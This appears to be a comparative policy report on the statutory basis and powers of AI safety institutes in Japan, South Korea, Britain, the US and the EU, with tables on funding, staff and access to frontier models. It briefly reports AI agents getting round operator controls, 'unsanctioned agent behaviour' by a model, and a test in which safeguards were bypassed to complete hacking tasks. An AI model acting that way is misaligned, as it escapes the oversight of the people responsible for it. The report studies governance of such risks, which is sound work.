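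The working group's draft of 18 November listed five matters for the law to cover:

- a duty on companies to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm, and a government power to demand reports
- a government power to recommend safety measures and then order them
- penalties for breaching a reporting duty or an order
- a larger role for J-AISI.

These rules would apply only to high-performance AI services with enough users in Japan, including foreign services. The working group was mainly concerned about models that could help people carry out cyberattacks or attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. It did not set a performance threshold, so it is unclear whether the rules would cover the example developer's model.

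If it were, the developer would have to report a serious accident and answer the government's demands for information. According to Infobae, the government has not chosen a deadline for accident reports, but the outline refers to the 15 days that California generally allows and the 72 hours in forthcoming laws in New York and Illinois. Nikkei reported that fines could reach 100 million yen (about US$627,000), roughly 30 times South Korea's maximum, but the official outline does not give a figure.

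Companies disagreed about the reporting duty at a hearing on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including a duty to report serious incidents. Google wanted to limit any reporting duty to cases such as incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan. This would reduce the burden on companies, but the government would not receive reports of near misses, which could help it prevent accidents.

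The amendment could also give J-AISI its first statutory basis, if the final bill names the institute as the working group's draft does. Infobae reports that J-AISI might carry out technical investigations. But the draft gives the power to demand reports to the state, and the government has not decided whether anyone should be able to inspect a company's premises. J-AISI might therefore analyse information that a ministry had obtained, but have no power to demand it itself.

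## How were the British, American and other Western institutes created, and what can they require?

Britain and the United States created their AI safety institutes by government decision, as South Korea and Japan did, and neither the British nor the American institute has a statutory basis. Both can test unreleased models only when developers agree. The European Union also began with an administrative decision, which set up an AI Office inside the European Commission. However, the EU's AI Act now lets the Commission demand information about general-purpose models and access to them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that refuse.

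### Britain: an institute inside a ministry

The British institute grew out of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, whose leader, Ian Hogarth, became the institute's first head. Yoo, Noh and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI Safety Institutes*, compare its structure to a start-up's. The government wanted to combine its own authority with the expertise and speed of a private company, so the research team reported directly to the technology secretary, then Michelle Donelan. In January 2024 the institute had about 100 staff, including some 30 technical experts.

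The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Unlike Japan's IPA, it is not a separate public body with its own statute. British ministers can hire staff and set up teams under their general powers, without a new act, as long as Parliament approves the department's spending. But these powers broadly cover only what any private person or company could do, so they do not let ministers demand access to a model.

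The government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and narrowed its work. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Letter AI Security Institute*, the institute would focus on the most serious risks, especially those relevant to national security, and not on bias or freedom of speech, which the department was dealing with in other ways. The department informed both Houses of Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, but did not need their approval. If an act had listed bias among the institute's functions, ministers would probably have had to ask Parliament to remove it.

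Yoo and colleagues report that the institute's researchers have priority access to leading companies' models and to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The government can allocate public computing as it likes, but access to the models depends on the companies' consent. The need for consent may be one reason the institute announced in May 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco, close to OpenAI and other American developers. The stated aim was to work with them more closely.

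At the Seoul summit that month, 14 Korean and foreign companies signed a more general pledge, which included taking account of feedback from AI safety institutes. The pledge was voluntary, so a company would not break the law by ignoring the feedback.

The institute doesn't need anyone's permission to test models that are already public or to release tools such as Inspect, its open-source evaluation software. It still fails all three tests, because no act deals with it.

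### The United States: an executive order and an older statute

The American institute began with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The government announced the institute at the Bletchley summit a few days later and placed it in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, had helped design the order.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It can tell an agency to use powers the agency already has under the constitution or an act of Congress, but can't create new powers over companies. The next president can revoke it, as President Donald Trump did with Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

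Biden's order used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law on industry and national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the federal government. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training computation, which South Korea later chose too. The Commerce Department oversaw the reporting, and the institute had no power of its own to demand anything. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order.

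The institute survived because NIST did not need the order to run it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021, added Section 22A, on AI, to NIST's statute. The section directs NIST to develop standards, guidelines and methods for AI, including a voluntary framework for managing risks. NIST published that framework in January 2023, ten months before the government announced the institute.

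Section 22A gives NIST, which hosts the American institute, a legal basis for work on AI evaluation but does not mention the institute. IPA's statute supports J-AISI in much the same way, though Section 22A is more specific because it deals with AI directly. Section 22A does not let NIST give orders to developers.

### Three names in three years

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials dropped the word "safety" to reflect a new focus on innovation and standards. Its work changed less than the new name suggests. ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement by an advocacy group, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission" and mentioned model evaluation and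 security weaknesses as part of it.

By October 2026 the American centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order had required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and "non-statutory documents". The president probably could not have changed the centre's legal name this way if Congress had written that name into an act.

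The centre's management is equally easy to change. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and that the head of NIST was its acting director. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. No act specifies how the government must choose the centre's director or whom the director reports to.

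Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The annual appropriation is a form of recognition, but it funds the centre's work without requiring the government to keep the centre. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the centre still "lacks a formal authorization from Congress".

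### What American developers have agreed to

The American institute has relied on agreements with developers from the start. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. Like J-AISI's memorandum with Anthropic, the agreements set out how the two sides would work together. No statute penalises a company for withdrawing from them.

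Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 kept the voluntary approach. FedScoop reports that under the order, the government asks for early access to AI models. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the order also creates a voluntary framework for assessing national security risks and rules out requiring developers to get a licence before release.

The centre's guidance is also voluntary. In October 2026, it and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover agents that take significant actions without instruction and so get round their operator's controls, but not agents that follow a hacker's hidden instructions. The practices recommend that developers report incidents to the government.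 South Korea's draft notice would make such reports compulsory.

The Commerce Department has stronger powers. Mills reports that in June 2026 it required Anthropic to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways round their safeguards. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Mills is the main source for this account, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also says the decision was formally the department's. It adds that the centre was only peripherally involved, both in this case and when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

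A company that needs an export licence has a strong reason to answer the department's questions, even though the licensing power is not itself a power to demand information. The United States therefore resembles South Korea in that the ministry above the institute can put legal pressure on a developer, while the institute cannot.

### Bills to put the American centre into law

Members of Congress made several proposals in 2026 that could change the centre's position.

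| Proposal | Date | Effect on the centre | Duties on developers | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | 26 February | Authorises it to develop standards and benchmarks | Standards are voluntary | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act (House) | Early June | Puts it into law, with $100 million a year for three years | Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the government | Discussion draft |
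| AI Security and Innovation Act (House, H.R. 9363) | Mid-June | Puts it into law, with $20 million a year for six years | None | Unanimous committee vote |
| American AI Security Act | 18 September | Unclear | At least one mandatory requirement | Introduced |

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that an earlier version of the Senate bill passed a Senate committee in 2024. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) says the centre would write its voluntary standards with industry.

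The Great American AI Act is the broadest of the four. Besides imposing a duty to report incidents, it would stop states from passing their own laws on how companies develop frontier models, although states could still regulate models after deployment. Section 102 of the draft covers the centre (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

H.R. 9363 made more progress than the Great American AI Act. The text of 16 June, before the committee considered it, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It says the commerce secretary "shall establish" a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST within 60 days. This is a duty, whereas Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act most likely gives the science minister a choice. The bill also has rules that Article 12 lacks:

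- The secretary must appoint a suitably qualified director within three months.
- The secretary may hire up to 15 technical experts on higher pay than normal civil service rules allow.
- The secretary must report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps.
- The director may send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

The director's duties would include evaluating American and foreign frontier systems and studying attacks such as tampering with a model or extracting it. The director would also define which systems count as "frontier", after research with developers and others. These duties cover the testing of companies' products more clearly than Korea AISI's six functions do.

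The bill would therefore meet the tests for a statutory basis and a list of functions, but it would not give the centre the power to require information. Companies would enter "voluntary agreements" for evaluations, and the bill expressly denies the director any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority.

The drafters instead tried to make companies more willing to share information. Under the bill, the centre could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. As a result, if a company voluntarily told the centre about a serious fault, a regulator might have to find evidence of it elsewhere before acting.

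The centre would also lose its statutory basis five years after the bill became law, when the section on the centre would expire. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, although the bill authorises funding until September 2032.

The debate was mainly about funding. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the annual figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because he did not yet know how much the centre would need. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science and technology official, agreed that the centre needed more resources, partly to recruit people who could earn much more in the private sector.

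There is no clear sign that the full House has voted on H.R. 9363. If the bill does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then take over the majority, Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, but the bill has support from both parties, which gives it a reasonable chance of returning.

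### Canada and France

According to Yoo and colleagues, Canada's institute began with C$50 million in the plan that Prime Minister Justin Trudeau published in April 2024, and the government launched the institute that November.

France first worked through Inria, its public research institute for computer science, which formed a partnership with the British institute in February 2024. A year later the French government brought Inria and other public bodies together as INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security, without creating a new legal entity.

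### The European AI Office

The EU created its AI Office before the AI Act was in force. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) describes this as urgent because the European Commission wanted to start preparing for the Act as soon as possible. The decision took effect on 21 February 2024, a week after J-AISI opened.

The office is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology. It follows the department's annual management plan, and its first officials were to come from existing staff there. Like the British institute, it has no separate legal personality.

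The office's tasks under the decision include developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks and investigating possible breaches of the Act. These overlap with the work of a safety institute, and the EU takes part in the international network. But the office also helps to enforce the law, and the decision requires it to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. It both promotes and supervises the industry, as South Korea's science ministry does.

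The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024, gives the office a statutory basis by defining it as a "function" of the Commission and referring back to the January decision. Under this definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces with *Article 88*, references to the office in the Act mean the Commission.

Under the same article, the Commission has exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it "shall entrust" the work to the AI Office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) writes that the office has "the sole authority" to enforce these rules. The office does carry out the enforcement, but the Commission formally holds the power and would keep it if it reorganised the office.

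The Act also sets some of the office's functions, such as evaluating models under Article 92. A fuller list is in the Commission's decision, which the Commission can revise by itself.

### How the EU can demand information and access

The current wording of the main powers is in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 101*. They apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. A typical case would go as follows:

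1. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.
2. The Commission sends a request under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires the provider to keep, or for any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline.
3. The provider must supply the information.
4. If the information is not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives.
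5. The Commission may request access to the model for this evaluation, and may appoint independent experts to carry it out.
6. If the provider refuses a request or gives misleading information, the Commission may fine it. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

Both EU articles use the word "request", as does Article 25 of Japan's AI Promotion Act. But the EU articles also say the provider "shall" supply what the Commission has requested, and Article 101 sets a fine for failing to do so. Japan's article contains neither a duty to comply nor a fine.

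The AI Office can evaluate a model without suspecting a breach when it is investigating "systemic risks", meaning serious risks from the most capable models that could spread across the EU. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists may start such an investigation. This power goes further than South Korea's Article 40, which is tied to breaches of certain duties.

Article 92 allows access through an API, which lets testers send a model tasks from their own software, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention the model's weights. A provider might argue that API access is enough, while the Commission might reply that some dangers are visible only in the model itself. Article 92 clearly allows officials to test the model, whereas the accounts of South Korea's Article 40 leave that in doubt.

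The maximum fine depends on the provider's size:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The percentage determines the maximum fine once turnover exceeds €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, over 10,000 times the Korean maximum. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. This delay resembles South Korea's grace period,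 except that the EU fixed the end date in advance.

The Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the formal powers if dialogue is not enough. The AI Office may lack the staff to use those powers often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, did not remove the powers to demand information and access.

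### The bodies compared

The developer in the South Korean and Japanese examples has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 20 times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. If the British or American institute asks to test the model, the developer can legally refuse, as it can in South Korea and Japan. If it also offers the model in the EU, the European Commission can demand access and fine it for refusing.

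In the table, "act" includes an EU regulation such as the AI Act.

| Body | How it began | Does an act give it a statutory basis? | Does an act list its functions? | Does it have its own information power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Government decision, 2023 | No | No | No |
| CAISSI (US) | Government decision after an executive order, 2023 | No; H.R. 9363 would provide one | No; H.R. 9363 would list them | No; H.R. 9363 would not add one |
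| Canada's institute | Government decision, 2024 | None known | None known | None known |
| INESIA (France) | Government decision, 2025 | None known | None known | None known |
| AI Office (EU) | Commission decision, 2024 | Yes, the AI Act | Partly; the fuller list is in the Commission's decision | No; the Commission holds it and entrusts the work to the office |
| Korea AISI | Government decision, 2024 | Yes, Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Yes, six functions | No; the science minister holds the act's powers |
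| J-AISI (Japan) | Government decision, 2024 | No; a planned amendment may provide one | No | No |

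## What difference does a statutory basis make in practice?

So far, a statutory basis has made little visible difference. Of the Korean, Japanese, British and American institutes, only Korea AISI has its own article in an act, yet it has just six technical evaluators and seems to have had little early access to new models. The British institute has no statutory basis and has tested some of the most capable models before their release. But in September 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model from the British institute, which could not legally demand access. An act that only named the institute would not have changed that. A power to require information might have, although the American government could probably still have blocked access.

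### The arguments on each side

The main argument for a statute is that it protects an institute from the government of the day, because only parliament can change an act. An act can also authorise funding for several years, which makes it easier to hire people and buy computing power.

ITIF considers Korea AISI the right body to test AI systems already in use, but wants parliament to authorise this work first. Express authorisation would help settle disputes with companies or other agencies about whether the institute should do this testing.

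The remaining argument for a statute is that testing should not depend on a company's goodwill. Some developers agree. According to SBS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that Congress should make independent safety tests compulsory for the most capable models and that an AI regulator similar to the American aviation authority was needed. This argument supports a power to require information from companies, but an act can make an institute permanent without giving it that power.

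One argument against a statute is that a government can act faster without one. It can set up an institute within months and move staff from one risk to another without asking parliament to amend a list of functions. It may also be able to run the institute more like a start-up, which could help it recruit people who would otherwise work for AI companies.

The other argument against a statute, at least one that grants powers, is that developers may share more with a body that cannot punish them. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that its "trusted relationships" enable it to test leading models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. After OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to the American government for voluntary review, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive" and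 said he expected close work with safety institutes to become more important, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Staff and money

Korea AISI remains small and poorly funded despite being named in an act. 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) reports that only six of the institute's staff carry out technical evaluations. Its budget and computing power are also far below those of the British, American and Japanese institutes.

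The 2027 budget is the first that the South Korean government has drawn up since Article 12 took effect. According to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026), the science ministry plans to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure but less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of parliament, obtained the figures from the ministry. Article 12 allows the government to fund the institute but does not seem to give the institute a strong claim on the budget.

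The table compares the four institutes. The conversions into dollars are approximate.

| Institute | Statutory basis in force? | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea AISI | Yes, since January 2026 | 6 technical evaluators (이데일리) | A share of the ministry's planned 2027 spending on AI safety and trust, which is under 30 billion won ($21 million) in total |
| J-AISI | No | About 30 (Japan AI Safety Institute) | 8.8 billion yen ($55 million) in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 |
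| American centre | No | 34 (이데일리) or about 60 (Japan AI Safety Institute) | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
| British institute | No | About 200 (both sources) | About $80 million a year |

These figures are not fully comparable. 이데일리 counts only technical evaluators at Korea AISI, but its figure for Britain matches J-AISI's estimate of the British institute's whole staff. The two sources may give different figures for the American centre because they count different people. The Japanese money came from a supplementary budget, so J-AISI can't rely on receiving as much every year.

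Even so, the table does not suggest that a statute brings money. Japan increased J-AISI's funding about 23-fold without one. H.R. 9363, the bill to put the American centre into law, would authorise more money than the centre has now, but Congress would still have to approve the spending. Strong legal powers do not guarantee staff either. J-AISI puts the EU's AI Office at about 60 people, far below the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for the office's work on general-purpose models.

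### What the institutes have tested

The British institute has the best public record of testing frontier models. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to only about 50 companies and organisations in a security programme called Project Glasswing. The British institute was one of them, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘미토스 후폭풍’ 속 앤트로픽 임원 방한* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the institute also tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it, and published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5.

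The American government also tests models before release, but the public learns much less about it. Under the executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for access up to 30 days before release. It finalised the rules for these tests by early August but had still not published them in September. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even confirm that a test took place. The public therefore cannot count the American evaluations and compare them with the British ones. An act could require publication, but Article 12 of South Korea's act does not.

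J-AISI has mainly published guides, tools, and reports on joint tests with foreign institutes. In its March 2026 annual report, it listed testing frontier models for misuse as future work, to be done once it had built a suitable test environment. It also wrote that Japan needed to find ways to work with companies on evaluations, citing the British and American institutes as examples.

Korea AISI does not appear to have published results from testing any frontier model before its release. It may have done some of this testing privately, but with six evaluators it could not do much.

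Special access is valuable because safeguards can hide a model's abilities. Seoul Shinmun describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Opus 5.5 model 50 simulated hacking tasks. The safeguards that ordinary users face stopped the model at the first step of every task, but it completed 34 with the permissions that Anthropic gives to approved security testers. An institute with only an ordinary account would have learned that the safeguards worked, but not what could happen if someone got round them.

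### South Korea's access to Mythos

South Korea's attempt to get access to Mythos is the best test so far of what Article 12 does for Korea AISI. In May 2026 an official at the science ministry said that Korea AISI and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) were both in contact with Anthropic. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the government wanted a Korean research body to join Project Glasswing, with the British institute as the model. The British institute already had access to Mythos, even though it has no statutory basis.

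On 3 June the Science Ministry confirmed that KISA had gained access to Mythos by joining Project Glasswing alongside major Korean companies, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. KISA was an understandable choice because it works on internet security and the programme is for finding and fixing security flaws. But the choice suggests that Article 12 did not make Korea AISI the obvious body to receive a powerful new model.

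South Korea soon lost its access. On 12 June the American government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. SBS reports that Anthropic suspended both models for every customer to comply. The Korean participants regained access after the restrictions ended, but it is not clear how much they have used Mythos.

On 18 June the science ministry announced a memorandum with Anthropic under which the company and Korea AISI are to develop ways to evaluate AI models and agents. According to ZDNet Korea, the two sides also plan to study how safe the models are in Korean and to run red-team tests on agents. The memorandum followed talks between the science minister and Amodei in February.

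The Korean memorandum resembles the one that J-AISI signed with Anthropic in October 2025 without having a statutory basis. The American institute's first agreements with developers, signed in 2024, were not legally binding either (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Article 12 may have helped convince Anthropic that Korea AISI would last, but there is no evidence of this. There is also no public sign that the memorandum has led to a completed test.

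### When Anthropic withheld a model from Britain

The British institute's access was less secure than it looked. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, which the company had never done before. De Zoete told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

Later that month Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company confirmed the request to ITPro.

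A British act that named the institute and listed model testing among its functions would have made no difference here, because Anthropic could still have declined.

An information power might have made a difference. It would have given Anthropic a legal duty to weigh against what was reportedly only a request from its own government. British ministers could also have used the power in negotiations, since they could have chosen when to enforce it.

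However, such a power would have limits when the developer is foreign. If the White House had issued an export control order, as the American government did in June, Anthropic could have broken American law by obeying British law, and it would almost certainly have followed American law. A British power might also apply only to models on sale in Britain, which would exclude tests before release. A government can threaten to keep a model off its market, but the threat is weak if its own companies want to use the model.

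### Do developers share more with bodies that cannot punish them?

The strongest evidence for this claim is that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a private American non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Even with these limits, their access appears to go well beyond what any of the four institutes is known to have.

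METR cannot fine Anthropic or order it to withdraw a model, which probably made the company more comfortable with the arrangement. But because access is voluntary, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

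The events of September fit the claim less well. The British institute has no power to punish Anthropic, but it did not receive Mythos 5.1. American organisations received the model, even though the American government had barred foreign nationals from two of the company's models three months earlier. Anthropic was evidently willing to work closely with a country whose government could hurt its business, and it may have felt it had little choice.

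The developer's nationality probably matters more than an institute's lack of powers. The French company Mistral, for example, planned to let French government bodies and security experts try its Large 4 model before its public release in October 2026. South Korea could use the same advantage. It funds a programme to develop its own large AI models, and could require participating companies to let Korea AISI test them. It could probably do this through the funding contracts, without changing Article 12.

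There is little evidence yet on whether a power to demand information damages trust. The European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it prefers to start with dialogue. South Korea's ministry is still in its grace period. If developers became less open with either body over the next few years, that would be much better evidence than anything available now.

### Survival, focus and recruitment

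Nobody has yet tested how well a statute protects an institute from abolition. All four institutes have outlasted the leaders who were in office when they opened: Rishi Sunak, Joe Biden, Fumio Kishida and Yoon Suk Yeol. Yoon lost office in April 2025, after parliament had passed Article 12 but before it took effect. The British and American institutes survived with new names and somewhat different missions.

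Britain dropped bias from its institute's remit in 2025 to concentrate on security. A statute could have made such a change harder, depending on how it described the institute's work. Korea AISI could make a similar change under Article 12, because the article defines its functions broadly and sets no priorities among risks. A more detailed list of functions would better protect neglected subjects, but it could also keep staff working on risks that had become less important.

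How quickly an institute can act also seems to depend on more than its legal form. According to J-AISI's annual report, Britain's institute sits inside a ministry, where policy and technical decisions are made together, while in Japan the Cabinet Office and several ministries decide on policy and then instruct J-AISI. Neither institute has a statutory basis, yet J-AISI complains that its layers of governance make it hard to react quickly.

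J-AISI also has trouble recruiting, even without a statute, because limits on public-sector pay still apply. An act could make hiring easier if it allowed higher pay, as H.R. 9363 would for some of the American centre's experts.

The argument about speed is more convincing when a country has no institute yet. Once one exists, parliament can legislate without interrupting the institute's work, as South Korea's did. Later changes to the law need not be very slow either, since the National Assembly amended the AI Basic Act before it took effect. But any proposal on Korea AISI would compete for attention with many other AI bills. According to ETNews, members of the current assembly had introduced 477 bills on AI by November 2026, more than four times the monthly rate of the previous assembly.

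### How much can four institutes show?

Four institutes are too few to separate the effect of a statute from that of other factors. The British institute opened a year before Korea AISI, has about 200 staff and planned an office near the main American developers. Any of these advantages could explain its better access. Britain is also a close security partner of the United States, though this did not protect the institute in September 2026.

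Article 12 has been in force for less than a year, so it has had little time to affect budgets, staff or relations with companies. A simple comparison of institutes with and without a statutory basis could also mislead. Governments may legislate for an institute because it is weak, as Japan is now considering, and the law would then look like the cause of the weakness.

The cases show that an institute can become influential without a statute, and that a statute alone does not make it so. Funding and good relations with developers explain the differences better than legal form does. But an institute can lose both quickly, and a statute is mostly useful when that happens. The record so far covers a period in which governments wanted these institutes to succeed, so it is weaker evidence of what would happen under a government that wanted to close one.

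### Proposals for change in South Korea

In 2025, before the AI Basic Act took effect, ITIF proposed that parliament remove the computation threshold from Article 32 and amend Article 12 so that Korea AISI can evaluate AI systems after companies release them. The institute would test models in fields where AI has a large impact, track failures and publish its findings. ITIF argues that a model that looks safe in a laboratory may behave differently in a hospital, bank or school. It also wants the tests to cover a system's energy use and whether users can understand its outputs.

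The proposal would fix two weaknesses in Article 12, which does not expressly cover product testing and contains no duty to publish. Testing released systems would also be fairly easy to start, because the institute could use many of them without special permission. But testing after release is too late for some dangers. If a model can help someone plan a cyberattack, the government would want to know before the public can use it.

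Removing the threshold could also leave the state with less information, because developers of the largest models might no longer have to send their safety results to the minister. ITIF does not propose giving Korea AISI the power to demand this information instead, and it wants strict limits on what the ministry can request under Article 40. The institute would have more to test but would still depend on companies for anything that ordinary users cannot see.

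In practice, six evaluators also could not test AI in any depth across health care, finance and education. ITIF proposes giving part of the work to another public body, the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, which would design tests for high-impact AI. The two bodies would need to agree on who tests what. Neither the ministry nor parliament seems to have replied publicly to the proposal.

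The government could consider it in its own review of the act. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* describes an early review, with a forum for industry, academics and civil society. The forum is probably the study group that the ministry set up in March 2026. The group has not announced any recommendation on Korea AISI, and the known debate has mostly been about companies' duties.

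In a separate decision on 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for AI legislation centred on the AI Basic Act, which may affect how parliament changes the act. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the framework would guide ministries when they write or amend their own laws. Making the act more central could make Article 12 more useful to Korea AISI, for example if other laws began to give the institute tasks. There is no sign yet that the government plans this.

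### Proposals for change in Japan and Britain

Japan is considering a bigger change than South Korea, since its planned bill may both let the state demand reports and give J-AISI a larger role. If J-AISI analyses those reports, it will benefit from the power to demand them without holding that power itself. Anthropic's support for binding rules in Japan suggests that such a power need not end cooperation.

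In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government does not appear to have committed to either. Such a bill would not necessarily strengthen the AI Security Institute, because Parliament could give all the new powers to the regulator and leave the institute as an adviser inside its ministry. The bill might also not mention the institute, just as the Diet did not mention J-AISI in Japan's 2025 AI law.

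The institute could still gain from such a bill if the regulator had to share what it learned. A clause that let the regulator demand access to a model and let the institute's staff test it would help the institute more than a clause that only confirmed its existence. Developers might then become more guarded with the institute's staff, because a bad result could lead directly to enforcement. Parliament could reduce this risk by limiting how the regulator may use information that a company shares voluntarily, as H.R. 9363 proposed in the United States.
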